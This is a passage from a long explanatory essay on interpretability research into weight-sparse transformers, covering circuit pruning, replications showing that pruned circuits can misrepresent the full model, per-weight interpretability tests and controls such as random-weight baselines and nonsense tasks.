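The team checked parts of this account on general Python code as well as on the task. The head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but the team had picked this node because it was unusually clear. They also tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value for all code. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output altogether. A constant query therefore keeps most of the head's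 benefit, but about 18 per cent depends on the query varying.

This circuit is also fairly separate from the rest of the model. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. The team thinks a person might have been able to find it by following the edges, without any examples of the task.

### How a model counts brackets

A second circuit closes lists of numbers in Python. The model has to choose between `]` for a flat list such as `[5, 3]` and `]]` for a nested list such as `[[5, 3]]`.

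As Gao and colleagues describe it, the computation has three steps:

1. An attention channel in the third layer becomes active at every opening bracket.
2. A head in that layer has a query close to zero, so it gives every token the same share. Its output is the average of the bracket signal over all the text so far, and the model treats this as the depth of the list.
3. A head in the fifth layer uses the depth signal as its query. By default it attends to a "sink", an extra option that contributes nothing. When the depth signal is strong enough, the head attends to the text instead and makes `]]` more likely.

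On this account, the model measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far, rather than counting depth. This is a good guide to depth only when the examples are of similar length and contain no other brackets. To see where it would fail, suppose the bracket signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model chooses `]]` when the average is above 0.15.

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Choice | Correct? |
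|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | Yes |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | No |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | No |

The full, unpruned model made both mistakes. When the team put a comment with a stray opening bracket above a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. The team also tested nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the model stopped predicting `]]`, and the depth signal weakened in step with its performance. The revised version of the paper adds that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists.

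### Why the prediction is better evidence than the circuit's size

The pruning method selects a circuit for being small and giving the right answers on the task, so those two properties are weak evidence that the model itself works the way the circuit does. There are an enormous number of possible subsets of nodes, and more than one may meet both criteria.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found this kind of ambiguity in transformers trained with the same top-weights method to predict steps in short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from a dense model and from one with 75 per cent of its weights set to zero. The two models appeared to share many of their important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A claim that two models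 use the same circuit can therefore depend on how the analysis breaks ties.

The bracket predictions are different because the long lists and stray brackets played no part in choosing the circuit. They also concern the full model, so they can't be a side effect of pruning. And they were surprising, because a model that counted depth by adding opening brackets and subtracting closing ones would be expected to get the long lists right. Both accounts fit the original task, but only the averaging account predicts the failures.

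It is less clear how much the long lists prove now that dense models fail on them too. Dense models may also average over the text, in which case the sparse circuit has revealed something general. But long nested lists may be hard for any small model, in which case the same failure could have been predicted from many wrong accounts. The depth signal is more specific evidence because it weakened along with the model's performance, as the averaging account requires. So is the stray bracket, which caused an error in the opposite direction. Still, these are two predictions from one circuit, and the evidence would be more convincing if researchers wrote down predictions for many circuits in advance and reported how many failed.

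### What the circuit descriptions leave out

Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only 3 of the 20 tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing unnecessary nodes that the pruning method had left in. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests individual weights more broadly and also finds weight-sparse models more interpretable than dense ones.

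The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string, is only partly explained. When the code first defines the variable, one attention head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a later head attends to the position that carries this name and copies the type from there. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. The team believes this is how the model solves the task, but says the parts are less cleanly separated than in the string circuit.

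The bracket circuit is even more entangled. The six channels in the description have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 such edges. The team doubts that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

The team left out some of these parts because they seemed redundant. For example, the fourth layer also writes to the depth channel, but its signal closely follows the third layer's, so the team removed it and strengthened the third layer's signal to compensate. To check this, they replaced the fourth layer's signal with a rescaled copy of the third layer's and measured the loss on ordinary code. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the signal to zero. The copy therefore preserves more than four-fifths of the signal's effect on the loss, but the description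 doesn't explain the rest. The team warns that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

Some nodes are also polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where the model still spreads concepts over several nodes that have other functions. Even a node with one clear meaning can be hard to describe fully, because the strength of its activation may matter. For instance, the depth channel activates at different strengths outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

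The team tested how common this is by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, which is one proxy for interpretability, but they generally did worse on this test, which is another.

Holding deleted nodes at their average is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. Suppose a deleted node varies between −1 and 1 on ordinary code, and the circuit gives wrong answers whenever the node is far from 0. Fixing the node at its average of 0 hides those errors. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, would let the node take any of its usual values. In early experiments, the team found that their circuits had much more trouble passing it.

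They had a good reason to fix nodes at their average values instead of patching in values from a paired prompt. In one version of the variable task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the nodes that copy the name have the same values in both. Swapping those values changes nothing, so patching would leave these nodes out of the circuit. Fixing them at their averages reveals their role.

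### The cost of weight sparsity

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is because the graphics chips that run most AI models get their speed from multiplying large solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. When the nonzero weights are scattered across a matrix, the chip must either process all the zeros as well or use its slower circuits.

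Training is also inefficient in other ways. The update must be computed for every weight to find which will be among the largest afterward, so much of the work is as heavy as for a dense model of the same width. Many neurons also become inactive during training and are wasted. Gao and colleagues expect improvements, but they argue that scattered weights will always be less efficient than dense ones, even on chips designed for them, because moving each weight separately takes extra wiring.

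They therefore think it unlikely that anyone will train a leading model this way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a post announcing the work, leogao (2025) says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. A year later, Barez and colleagues still list the amount of computing required and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as obstacles.

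### Bridges to dense models

Even if weight-sparse models are too inefficient to use, they might help explain the dense models that people do use. To that end, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with "bridges". Each attention module and each MLP has a bridge before it, with an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

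Accurate translation isn't enough, because the two models could have matching activations at one point and then use them differently. The team therefore also runs mixed models, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Training minimises

pretraining loss + translation error + difference between the mixed models' predictions and the dense model's

A four-layer model has eight modules, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which of the two models each module comes from. The team trains only on the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

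To test the bridges, they used them to change the dense model's behaviour. They found a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark and measured how its activation differed between single and double marks. They then added the translated difference to the dense model's activations:

change to dense model = strength × (activation for single − activation for double) × bridge direction

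The dense model was reading a string that began with a double quotation mark. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, the model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, the team changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, as lines beginning with `while` do. The dense model became more likely to add a colon to a line that didn't need one, though the effect was weaker.

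This evidence is preliminary, as the team says. It comes from two tasks on one four-layer model, with nodes that the researchers picked by hand. Pushing the dense model's activations in a certain direction changes its answer, so the dense model uses information along that direction, but it might compute that information quite differently from the sparse model. A much simpler method, such as subtracting the dense model's average activations for one kind of mark from its average for the other, might also have found a direction that works just as well. A stronger test would be to take a surprising failure predicted by a bridged sparse circuit, like the one on long lists, and check whether the dense model fails on the same inputs for the same reason.

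The team also found that the same tokens tend to be hard for sparse and dense models to predict, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only the models' outputs, and two models can make similar predictions by different means.

Another way to avoid training a sparse model from scratch is to make an existing one sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention and reports that fewer components then take part in specific behaviours. Researchers can then study circuits in the model itself, without having to trust a bridge between it and a separate sparse model. However, the method deals mainly with which tokens attend to which and leaves the MLP weights dense.

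## Whether those circuits show what the sparse models compute

The small circuits that Gao and colleagues found explain a sparse model only if the unpruned model works the same way. In February 2026, Drori tested this in a replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable, but four checks suggested that the way they work can differ from how the unpruned model works.

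### A replication on short stories

Drori trained three sparse models and one dense model on SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple stories. All four had two layers. Between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of the sparse models' weights were nonzero, which gave them 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, compared with 1.4 million in the dense model. There were three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** Continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she".
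- **Two names.** Continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The right pronoun refers to the first name.
- **Questions.** Choose between a question mark and a full stop at the end of a sentence.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

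The circuits also seemed to make sense. In one question circuit, an attention head gives more weight to earlier words. Words such as "why" and "do" raise its output, and pronouns lower it. The output is therefore positive for "do you", which usually begins a question, and negative for "you do", which usually doesn't. Weight-sparse training is meant to make this kind of explanation possible, and a reader would have little reason to doubt it.

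### Solving a task that makes no sense

Drori had reason to doubt that the circuits show what the sparse models compute. Earlier studies had found that similar pruning methods could get good results on image tasks from untrained networks with random weights. Pruning doesn't change any weights, but choosing which nodes to keep can still fit a model to a task. Even with only 1,000 nodes to choose from, there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30.

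Pruning can produce an answer that the full model doesn't give. Suppose five nodes add 4, 2, −3, −2 and −1 to the score for a certain word. These sum to zero, so the full model doesn't favor the word. If pruning keeps only the first two nodes, they add 6 to the score, and the pruned model favors the word.

To see whether this happens in practice, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. For example, the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods" with another "when". A good model of English would not do this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word more than 95 per cent of the time.

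Part of this circuit may reflect what the model computes. The model has to distinguish male names from female ones to choose pronouns, so pruning might have needed only to connect that information to the wrong words. But someone who saw the circuit without knowing how the model behaves could conclude that the model had learned a strange rule about "is" and "when".

The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that pruning finds a smaller circuit when the model has learned the task. One commenter on the post made a related objection that a search through enough random pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but we can still learn something about a screw's purpose from its shape. Still, 30 nodes is a small circuit by the standards of this research, so a circuit's size is hard to interpret without a nonsense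 version of the same task for comparison.

### How pruning changes the parts it keeps

In the second check, Drori compared how a circuit's parts behave in the pruned and full models. One pronoun circuit uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name, as expected. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the pruned model the head attends equally to every word.

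The circuit still works because pruning kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In a seven-token prompt, the head now gives the name one-seventh of its attention, but the other six tokens add almost nothing, so the output depends on the name. The full model can't rely on this because its head also copies information about the other words. The circuit therefore gives the right answer but omits the step the model uses to find the name.

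Individual nodes can also change their role, which was the third problem. Their weights stay the same, but they receive different inputs once pruning has removed other nodes. Drori gives three examples:

| Task | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | Negative for female names, near zero otherwise | Positive for male names, near zero otherwise |
| Two names | Shows the gender of the first name at the end of the prompt | Does not depend on the first name at the end of the prompt |
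| Questions | Negative for questions, near zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions at the end of the sentence |

The first change is fairly mild, since the node separates male from female names in both models. The other two are more serious. For example, the label "question detector" fits the third node in the pruned circuit but is wrong for the full model. Researchers should therefore look at a node's activations in the full model before labelling it, even if they found it by pruning.

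These examples also show why checking that a circuit is necessary isn't enough. Gao and colleagues did this by removing the circuit from the full model, but its nodes could matter there for a different reason from the one the circuit suggests.

Drori also ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed from the full model. Every circuit Drori examined was missing many of the 20 highest-ranked nodes. However, the missing nodes often responded to nearly everything, in no clear pattern. Drori suspects that they mainly keep the model's activations in their normal range, so their absence is weaker evidence against the circuits than the changed roles are.

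### When both names have the same gender

The fourth check was whether a circuit makes the same predictions as the full model on new inputs. For the task with two names, Drori used only prompts in which one name was male and the other female. Two rules give the right answer on every such prompt:

| First name | Second name | Correct pronoun | Rule A: match the first name | Rule B: use the opposite of the second name |
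|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The rules disagree only on the last two rows, which the pruning data did not include. One of the sparse models was right 89 per cent of the time when the names had different genders and 81 per cent when they had the same gender. It must have been relying mainly on rule A, because rule B would have been wrong on every same-gender prompt.

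Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those 77 gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the names had the same gender. A circuit that had learned nothing about such prompts would be right about half the time, so these circuits were following rule B.

The model may contain some version of rule B, which could be why it did slightly worse on same-gender prompts. But a circuit that contains only rule B is a misleading account of a model that is right 81 per cent of the time. The result of pruning also depended heavily on the random starting point, so two researchers could prune the same model with the same settings and reach opposite conclusions about how it chooses a pronoun.

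Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would presumably rule out these circuits, but it wouldn't solve the general problem, because researchers can't list every rule that happens to fit their examples.

### How layer normalisation helps a pruned circuit

Pruned circuits can also exploit the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream just before the model scores the possible next tokens. Drori found that the stream is smaller in the pruned model because fewer nodes write to it, so the normalisation enlarges it more. The same kind of rescaling restored faint signals in SoLU models.

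Suppose that, in the full model, ten nodes each add 0.3 to the stream in the direction that favours "she", for a total of 3. All the other nodes together add 4 in a direction at right angles to it, which doesn't affect the choice of pronoun. The stream's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If normalisation rescales this to a length of 1, the signal for "she" becomes

3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

Now suppose pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and only a tenth of everything else. The length falls to √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the signal is

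0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

One node now appears to have the effect of ten. If pruning removed everything else, the signal would be 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, and the circuit would favour "she" more strongly than the full model does.

To prevent this, Drori ran the full model first, recorded the number each normalisation divided its input by, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the single node's signal would then be only 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06, so the circuit would need more nodes. As expected, freezing these numbers made the circuits much larger at the same task loss, which shows that some of their apparent simplicity had come from the rescaling.

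Freezing the scales didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful, though. The resulting circuits handled same-gender prompts better in the sparse model that was right on 81 per cent of them but, to Drori's surprise, worse in a smaller sparse model. One possible reason is that Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice could have affected every run. Drori still thinks freezing the scales is right, but it is not a complete solution.

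### What the replication leaves open

Drori's pruning method set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had held them at their average values. Drori made the change early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later wrote that using averages might have given more faithful ones. Those circuits would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

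Using averages instead of zeros might reduce some of the problems. A deleted node would still add its average to the residual stream, so the stream would shrink less unless most averages were close to zero. For this reason, and because the four checks used smaller models trained on stories instead of code, they don't show how often Gao and colleagues' own circuits are unfaithful. One commenter was surprised that zeros had given smaller circuits, since averages had generally given smaller ones in the commenter's own experiments.

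But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using averages doesn't fully solve the problem either. Their pruning can also keep nodes that push towards the right answer while holding the nodes that normally counteract them at their average values.

Drori's choice of zeros illustrates Goodhart's law. Researchers in this field judge a method by how small its circuits are at a given task loss, and using zeros improved that measure. Drori concludes that improving it further is likely to produce appealing but misleading explanations. Drori's post presents the results as evidence against the pruning method, but as little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising.

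### Choosing the worst nodes to remove

A reply to Drori's post suggests a stricter way to prune. The commenter had seen similar problems in another kind of model analysis and blamed them on removing every node outside the circuit at once. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can find a set to remove whose effects cancel out.

Suppose a circuit favours "her" over "his" by 1 point. Outside the circuit, one node adds 4 points for "her" and another adds 4 points for "his". These cancel out, so the model favours "her" by 1 point both before and after pruning removes the two nodes. This makes the circuit look complete, but it omits two nodes that affect the answer. If only the node that favours "her" is removed, the model favours "his" by 3 points.

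If there are n nodes outside the circuit, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which of them to remove. Ordinary pruning checks only the case where all of them are removed. Stochastic ablation removes random selections of the outside nodes, while adversarial ablation uses a second optimiser to search for the selection whose removal does the most damage. A circuit passes only if it gives the right answer whichever outside nodes are present. According to the reply, this also makes it unnecessary to freeze layer normalisation. That seems plausible, because the circuit can no longer rely on the rest of the stream being absent.

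In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) show how much difference an adversary can make. They split the weights of an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters into thousands of simple parts and looked for the parts that make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

| Parts kept | All other parts removed | Other parts weakened at random | Other parts weakened by an adversary |
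|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without an adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, found with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts pass the usual test easily, and they still give the right answer when "princess" becomes "lady". But the adversary can reduce the probability of "her" to almost zero without changing any of them, so other parts of the model must also affect the prediction. Braun and colleagues explain that the six parts promote "her" but can't suppress the computations that lead to other words.

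Random weakening (stochastic ablation) didn't reveal the problem, perhaps because harmful combinations are rare. For this circuit at least, relying on that test would have been falsely reassuring. The six parts also made "her" much more likely than the full model does, which should have been a warning, because a faithful account of the model would reproduce its uncertainty as well as its best guess.

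The six-part circuit is partly right. Its parts match the strongest ones in the two main pathways of the 150-part circuit. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". But the six-part circuit is incomplete, and presenting it as complete would be misleading. Braun and colleagues think the same problem probably affects a large fraction of published circuits.

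It is hard to decide how strong the adversary in adversarial ablation should be. A very strong one can combine many tiny, accidental effects from unused parts of the network and make even a good account fail the test. The reply to Drori suggests making the adversary choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of examples, so that it can't tailor the damage to each one. Braun and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, but they suggest testing the kinds of removal that people are likely to use when studying or editing the model.

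Their model is dense, so the experiment doesn't show how large a sparse model's circuits would be under the stricter test. Even if both kinds of model needed many more nodes, the sparse models' circuits might still be smaller than the dense models'. To find out, Drori recommends repeating Gao and colleagues' comparison with a more faithful pruning method.

### Testing one weight at a time

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim published *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which tests, without pruning, whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. The test removes only one weight and leaves the rest of the model in place, so it can't build a circuit out of effects that happen to cancel.

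The test has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. A rule might be "the current word is `import` or `from`".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure the loss. Then restore it only where the rule doesn't apply, and measure the loss again.
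4. Keep the rule with the best score and test it on new text.

Let L be the loss of the normal model and L₀ the loss without the weight. L_rule is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies, and L_other is the loss when it is present only everywhere else. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) ÷ (L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L_other − L) ÷ (L₀ − L)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

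Recovery measures how much of the weight's effect returns when the weight works only in the places the rule specifies. The inverse measures how much returns when it works only in the other places. A good rule has a recovery close to 1 and an inverse close to 0.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, so the recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8.

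A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, a rule that applied to all text would get a perfect score for every weight. A random rule that applied to half of the text would score about 0.5, below the threshold.

Python statements that load other code begin with `import` or `from`. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule about these words had a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0. Removing the weight changed the model's loss by only 0.00042, but that is a large effect for a single weight. Removing many of the others changes the loss by less than a hundredth as much.

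### How many weights pass

The test covered four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code, one sparse and one dense model from Drori's replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters.

Scores on the original text are too high because the method picks the best of many rules, and some will fit that text by luck. Scoring the rules on new text corrects for this, but a rule can also fit one new sample by luck. The researchers therefore scored each weight on ten separate samples. They called a weight robustly interpretable only if its score passed the threshold and was reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight's score would be.

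An earlier version of the paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported the share that passed on new text as 17 to 35 per cent in the sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent in the dense ones. Far fewer weights pass the robust test:

| Model | Passed on new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9% | 1.5% |
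| Pythia-70m, dense | 5% | 0.4% |

The sparse models keep roughly half of their interpretable weights under the stricter, robust test, while the dense models keep less than a fifth. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same basic design and were trained on the same stories. The sparse one has about twice the dense one's share of interpretable weights on new text, and more than six times its share under the robust test.

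Resampling also shows why the dense models lose so much. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between weights. In Pythia, 47 per cent did, so more than half came from the particular text the researchers used.

The final paper's abstract says that 12 to 31 per cent of a sparse model's weights are interpretable. Each end of that range is higher than the corresponding robust rate, 9.6 or 15.0 per cent, so the range must rest on a less strict standard. It probably includes weights whose rules worked on new text but were not reliable enough to pass the robust test. The robust rates are a better guide to how much of a model someone could expect to understand this way.

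Even those rates depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching the writer changed the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models generally found more good rules. But the four models being explained ranked in the same order with every writer the researchers tried, and at every threshold. The finding that sparse models do better is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage.

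### What a rule for one weight explains

The sparse models' advantage may come partly from each weight having a larger effect. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one often has an effect too small to measure reliably, and a good rule may fail because of noise. Effect size can't explain the whole gap, because even the rules for dense weights with larger effects worked less well on new text than the rules for sparse weights.

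The rules are also simple. Most use only the current word or the one next to it, and none can use meanings, such as whether a phrase describes a person. More flexible rules might therefore explain more weights. For example, one weight in the circuit for closing strings helps stop the model from closing a string too early. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, since a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rule could also use the previous eight tokens, its score rose to 0.83.

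Reading weights can add detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Several of its incoming weights raise its activation for such verbs, while others lower it for verbs of thought, such as "believed". The label "speech verbs" doesn't show that the neuron also separates speaking from thinking. But 66 of the neuron's 86 incoming weights had effects too small for the test to measure.

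A good rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes or how later parts of the model use that contribution. The test can also miss weights that do the same job, because removing only one may change very little. All the new text came from the same kind of source as the original, so the results don't show whether the rules would still hold after a change like the one from opposite-gender to same-gender names.

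The paper argues that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if its zero weights are counted. This is true in the sense that a missing connection needs no explanation, and the zeros do leave less to read. But they don't explain what the remaining weights do, and at least 85 per cent of those weights had no robust rule.

### Readable parts and unreliable circuits

Pruning often gave a false account of how Drori's sparse models choose a pronoun. But in the sparse model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, many more of the weights had reliable rules than in its dense counterpart. Both results make sense if weight-sparse training makes individual connections easier to understand, but pruning is a poor way to find out how those connections work together. On this evidence, sparse training makes models more legible, but not fully legible.

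The evidence for the circuits themselves is weaker and varies by circuit. Gao and colleagues' circuit for counting brackets relies on a head that attends equally to every token, and Drori showed that pruning can create such a pattern when the full model has none. But Gao and colleagues also used that circuit to correctly predict two of the full model's mistakes. The average sixteenfold difference in circuit size has no such support, because it rests entirely on circuits chosen for being small and solving their tasks.

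## How to test whether legibility is real

Pruning made some of Drori's circuits look simpler than the models they came from. In other cases the analysis was sound, and the problem was in the model or in what its training objective did not constrain. These problems need different tests.

### How apparent legibility came apart from the computation

| Route | What looked readable | What the computation did | A check that exposes it |
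|---|---|---|---|
| Extra precision in a score | Accurate concept scores | Used small differences between scores with the same meaning | Compare predictions from the scores with predictions from the true concepts |
| Small signals rescaled later | A few strong activations among many faint ones | Restored the faint signals in layer normalisation | Read the values after the rescaling, or freeze its scale |
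| Unconstrained side routes | Named concepts, or separate clusters | Sent information through free units, residuals or attention | Replace the side route's output with its average |
| Wiring mistaken for function | Groups of neurons with few connections between them | Did the same job in several groups | Remove each group, and do the same in an ordinary model |
| Arbitrary choice among equivalent solutions | Independent latents | Mixed several factors in each latent | Retrain from new random seeds and compare with known factors |
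| An analysis tool that creates structure | A small circuit that solves the task | Used steps that the circuit lacks | Run the tool on a nonsense task |

Leaked scores, rescaled signals and side routes all arise because the designer constrains one part of the model and training routes information through another. Closing one route may only shift the information to a different one.

Modularity penalties and disentanglement losses don't directly optimize for the property the designer wants. Training for longer won't fix this, but labels or further assumptions might.

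If pruning is at fault, the remedy is a better tool, and nobody has to retrain anything.

### A measure that played no part in training

The simplest precaution is to score the finished model on a measure of legibility that was not used to train or select it. A high score then cannot be due only to training or selection for that score.

Picking the model with the best readability score tends to inflate that score, even when the measure is not in the loss. Suppose a team trains 20 models that all have a true readability of 0.60, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.05. The best of the 20 will score about 0.69 on average. If the team measures that model again on fresh examples, it will score about 0.60 on average.

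Testing on fresh examples removes the effect of luck on a score, but not the gap between what the score measures and legibility. Addressing that gap takes a different kind of measure. For example, a team that tuned a concept bottleneck model for concept accuracy could check a leakage score, and a team that chose a circuit for its size could check the circuit's behaviour on new inputs.

A second measure can miss the same problem as the first. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which either the features' directions or their activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting a property of the text from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used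 features to edit the model's behaviour. The three measures agreed with one another, but none clearly distinguished the trained autoencoders from the largely random ones.

A measure can change meaning even when it is kept out of the loss. SoLU's blinded test was not in the loss, but the activation function still changed how much strong activations revealed about weak ones.

### Random weights, random concepts and nonsense tasks

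In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many places that some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same kind of control to neural networks by running the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. In its example, the weights of BERT, an early language model, were random, but a simple classifier could still partly recover from the model's activations whether a film review was positive.

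For pruning, the random control can perform as well as a trained network, or nearly so. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) searched an image network with 69 million random weights for 30 per cent to keep, without changing any of the weights. The resulting subnetwork classified 73.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same percentage as a fully trained network of about the same size. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found random subnetworks for translation that reached 92 to 98 per cent of a trained transformer's score when they used word representations from a trained model.

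Ramanujan and colleagues explain this with a simple argument. If q is the chance that any one random subnetwork is good enough, and there are S of them to try, the chance that none is good enough is roughly

(1 − q)^S

If one in a billion subnetworks were good enough, ten billion independent tries would leave about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none. A network with only 34 weights already has 17 billion subnetworks. These overlap, so the tries aren't independent and the estimate is rough, but it explains why wider networks made the search easier even when the final subnetwork stayed the same size.

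These masks are an extreme case. Choosing 30 per cent of 69 million weights can encode about 61 million bits of information, while choosing 30 nodes out of 1,000, as in a small language circuit, can encode only about 190 bits. The random image network therefore shows that a search can replace training, but not that this happens in a typical node circuit. Drori's nonsense task about "when" and "is" is closer to the usual case, and the search still succeeded there with far fewer possible choices.

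Each control tests something different. Random weights show whether a result depends on training, and random concept names or shuffled labels show whether it depends on the concepts' meaning. A nonsense task shows whether the tool can produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do. For claims about individual neurons, a team can also rotate a layer's activations at random. If the rotated axes are just as readable, the readability isn't specific to the neurons.

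Most of these controls take little compute. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic statistical test, because a real model that was no better than random would beat all 20 only 1 time in 21 (4.8 per cent). *Break It Down* (2023), which looked for subnetworks that handle separate parts of a task, reran its whole mask search on random models. It acknowledged that finding such subnetworks there would have seriously undermined its interpretation.

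Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that sparse autoencoders often got similar readability scores from trained and untrained language models. A feature of an untrained model might really respond to the word "cat", because text has plenty of structure before a model processes it, but the feature's score doesn't show that the model learned anything about cats. Heap and colleagues suggest also measuring how abstract the features are.

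Beating a random network is a weak test, though. The bank's loan model would pass it easily, even with the postcode hidden in its "income" unit.

### Dense models matched on loss and on width

Researchers should compare a sparse model with at least two dense baselines. One should have the same loss, to rule out that the sparse model is readable only because it performs worse. The other should have the same width, to rule out that the sparse model's readability comes from having more neurons.

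Two models with the same average loss can still differ on the behaviour under study. For example, one of two models with equal loss on code may be much better at closing brackets, and its bracket circuit may be larger because it does more. The comparison should therefore also match the models' performance on the task being studied.

A fair comparison also requires analyzing both models the same way. If a team tries 256 pruning settings on its sparse model and 10 on the dense one, the sparse circuits will probably be smaller for that reason alone. Shared software makes this easier. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, combines 13 circuit-finding methods in one workflow, with six diagnostics and matched baselines.

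Comparing a sparsely trained model with a baseline can show whether the training made a difference, as it did when Golechha and colleagues withdrew their claim about specialised clusters. This doesn't establish that an explanation is true, because the tool used to interpret the two models may be misleading about both.

### Interventions and causal scrubbing

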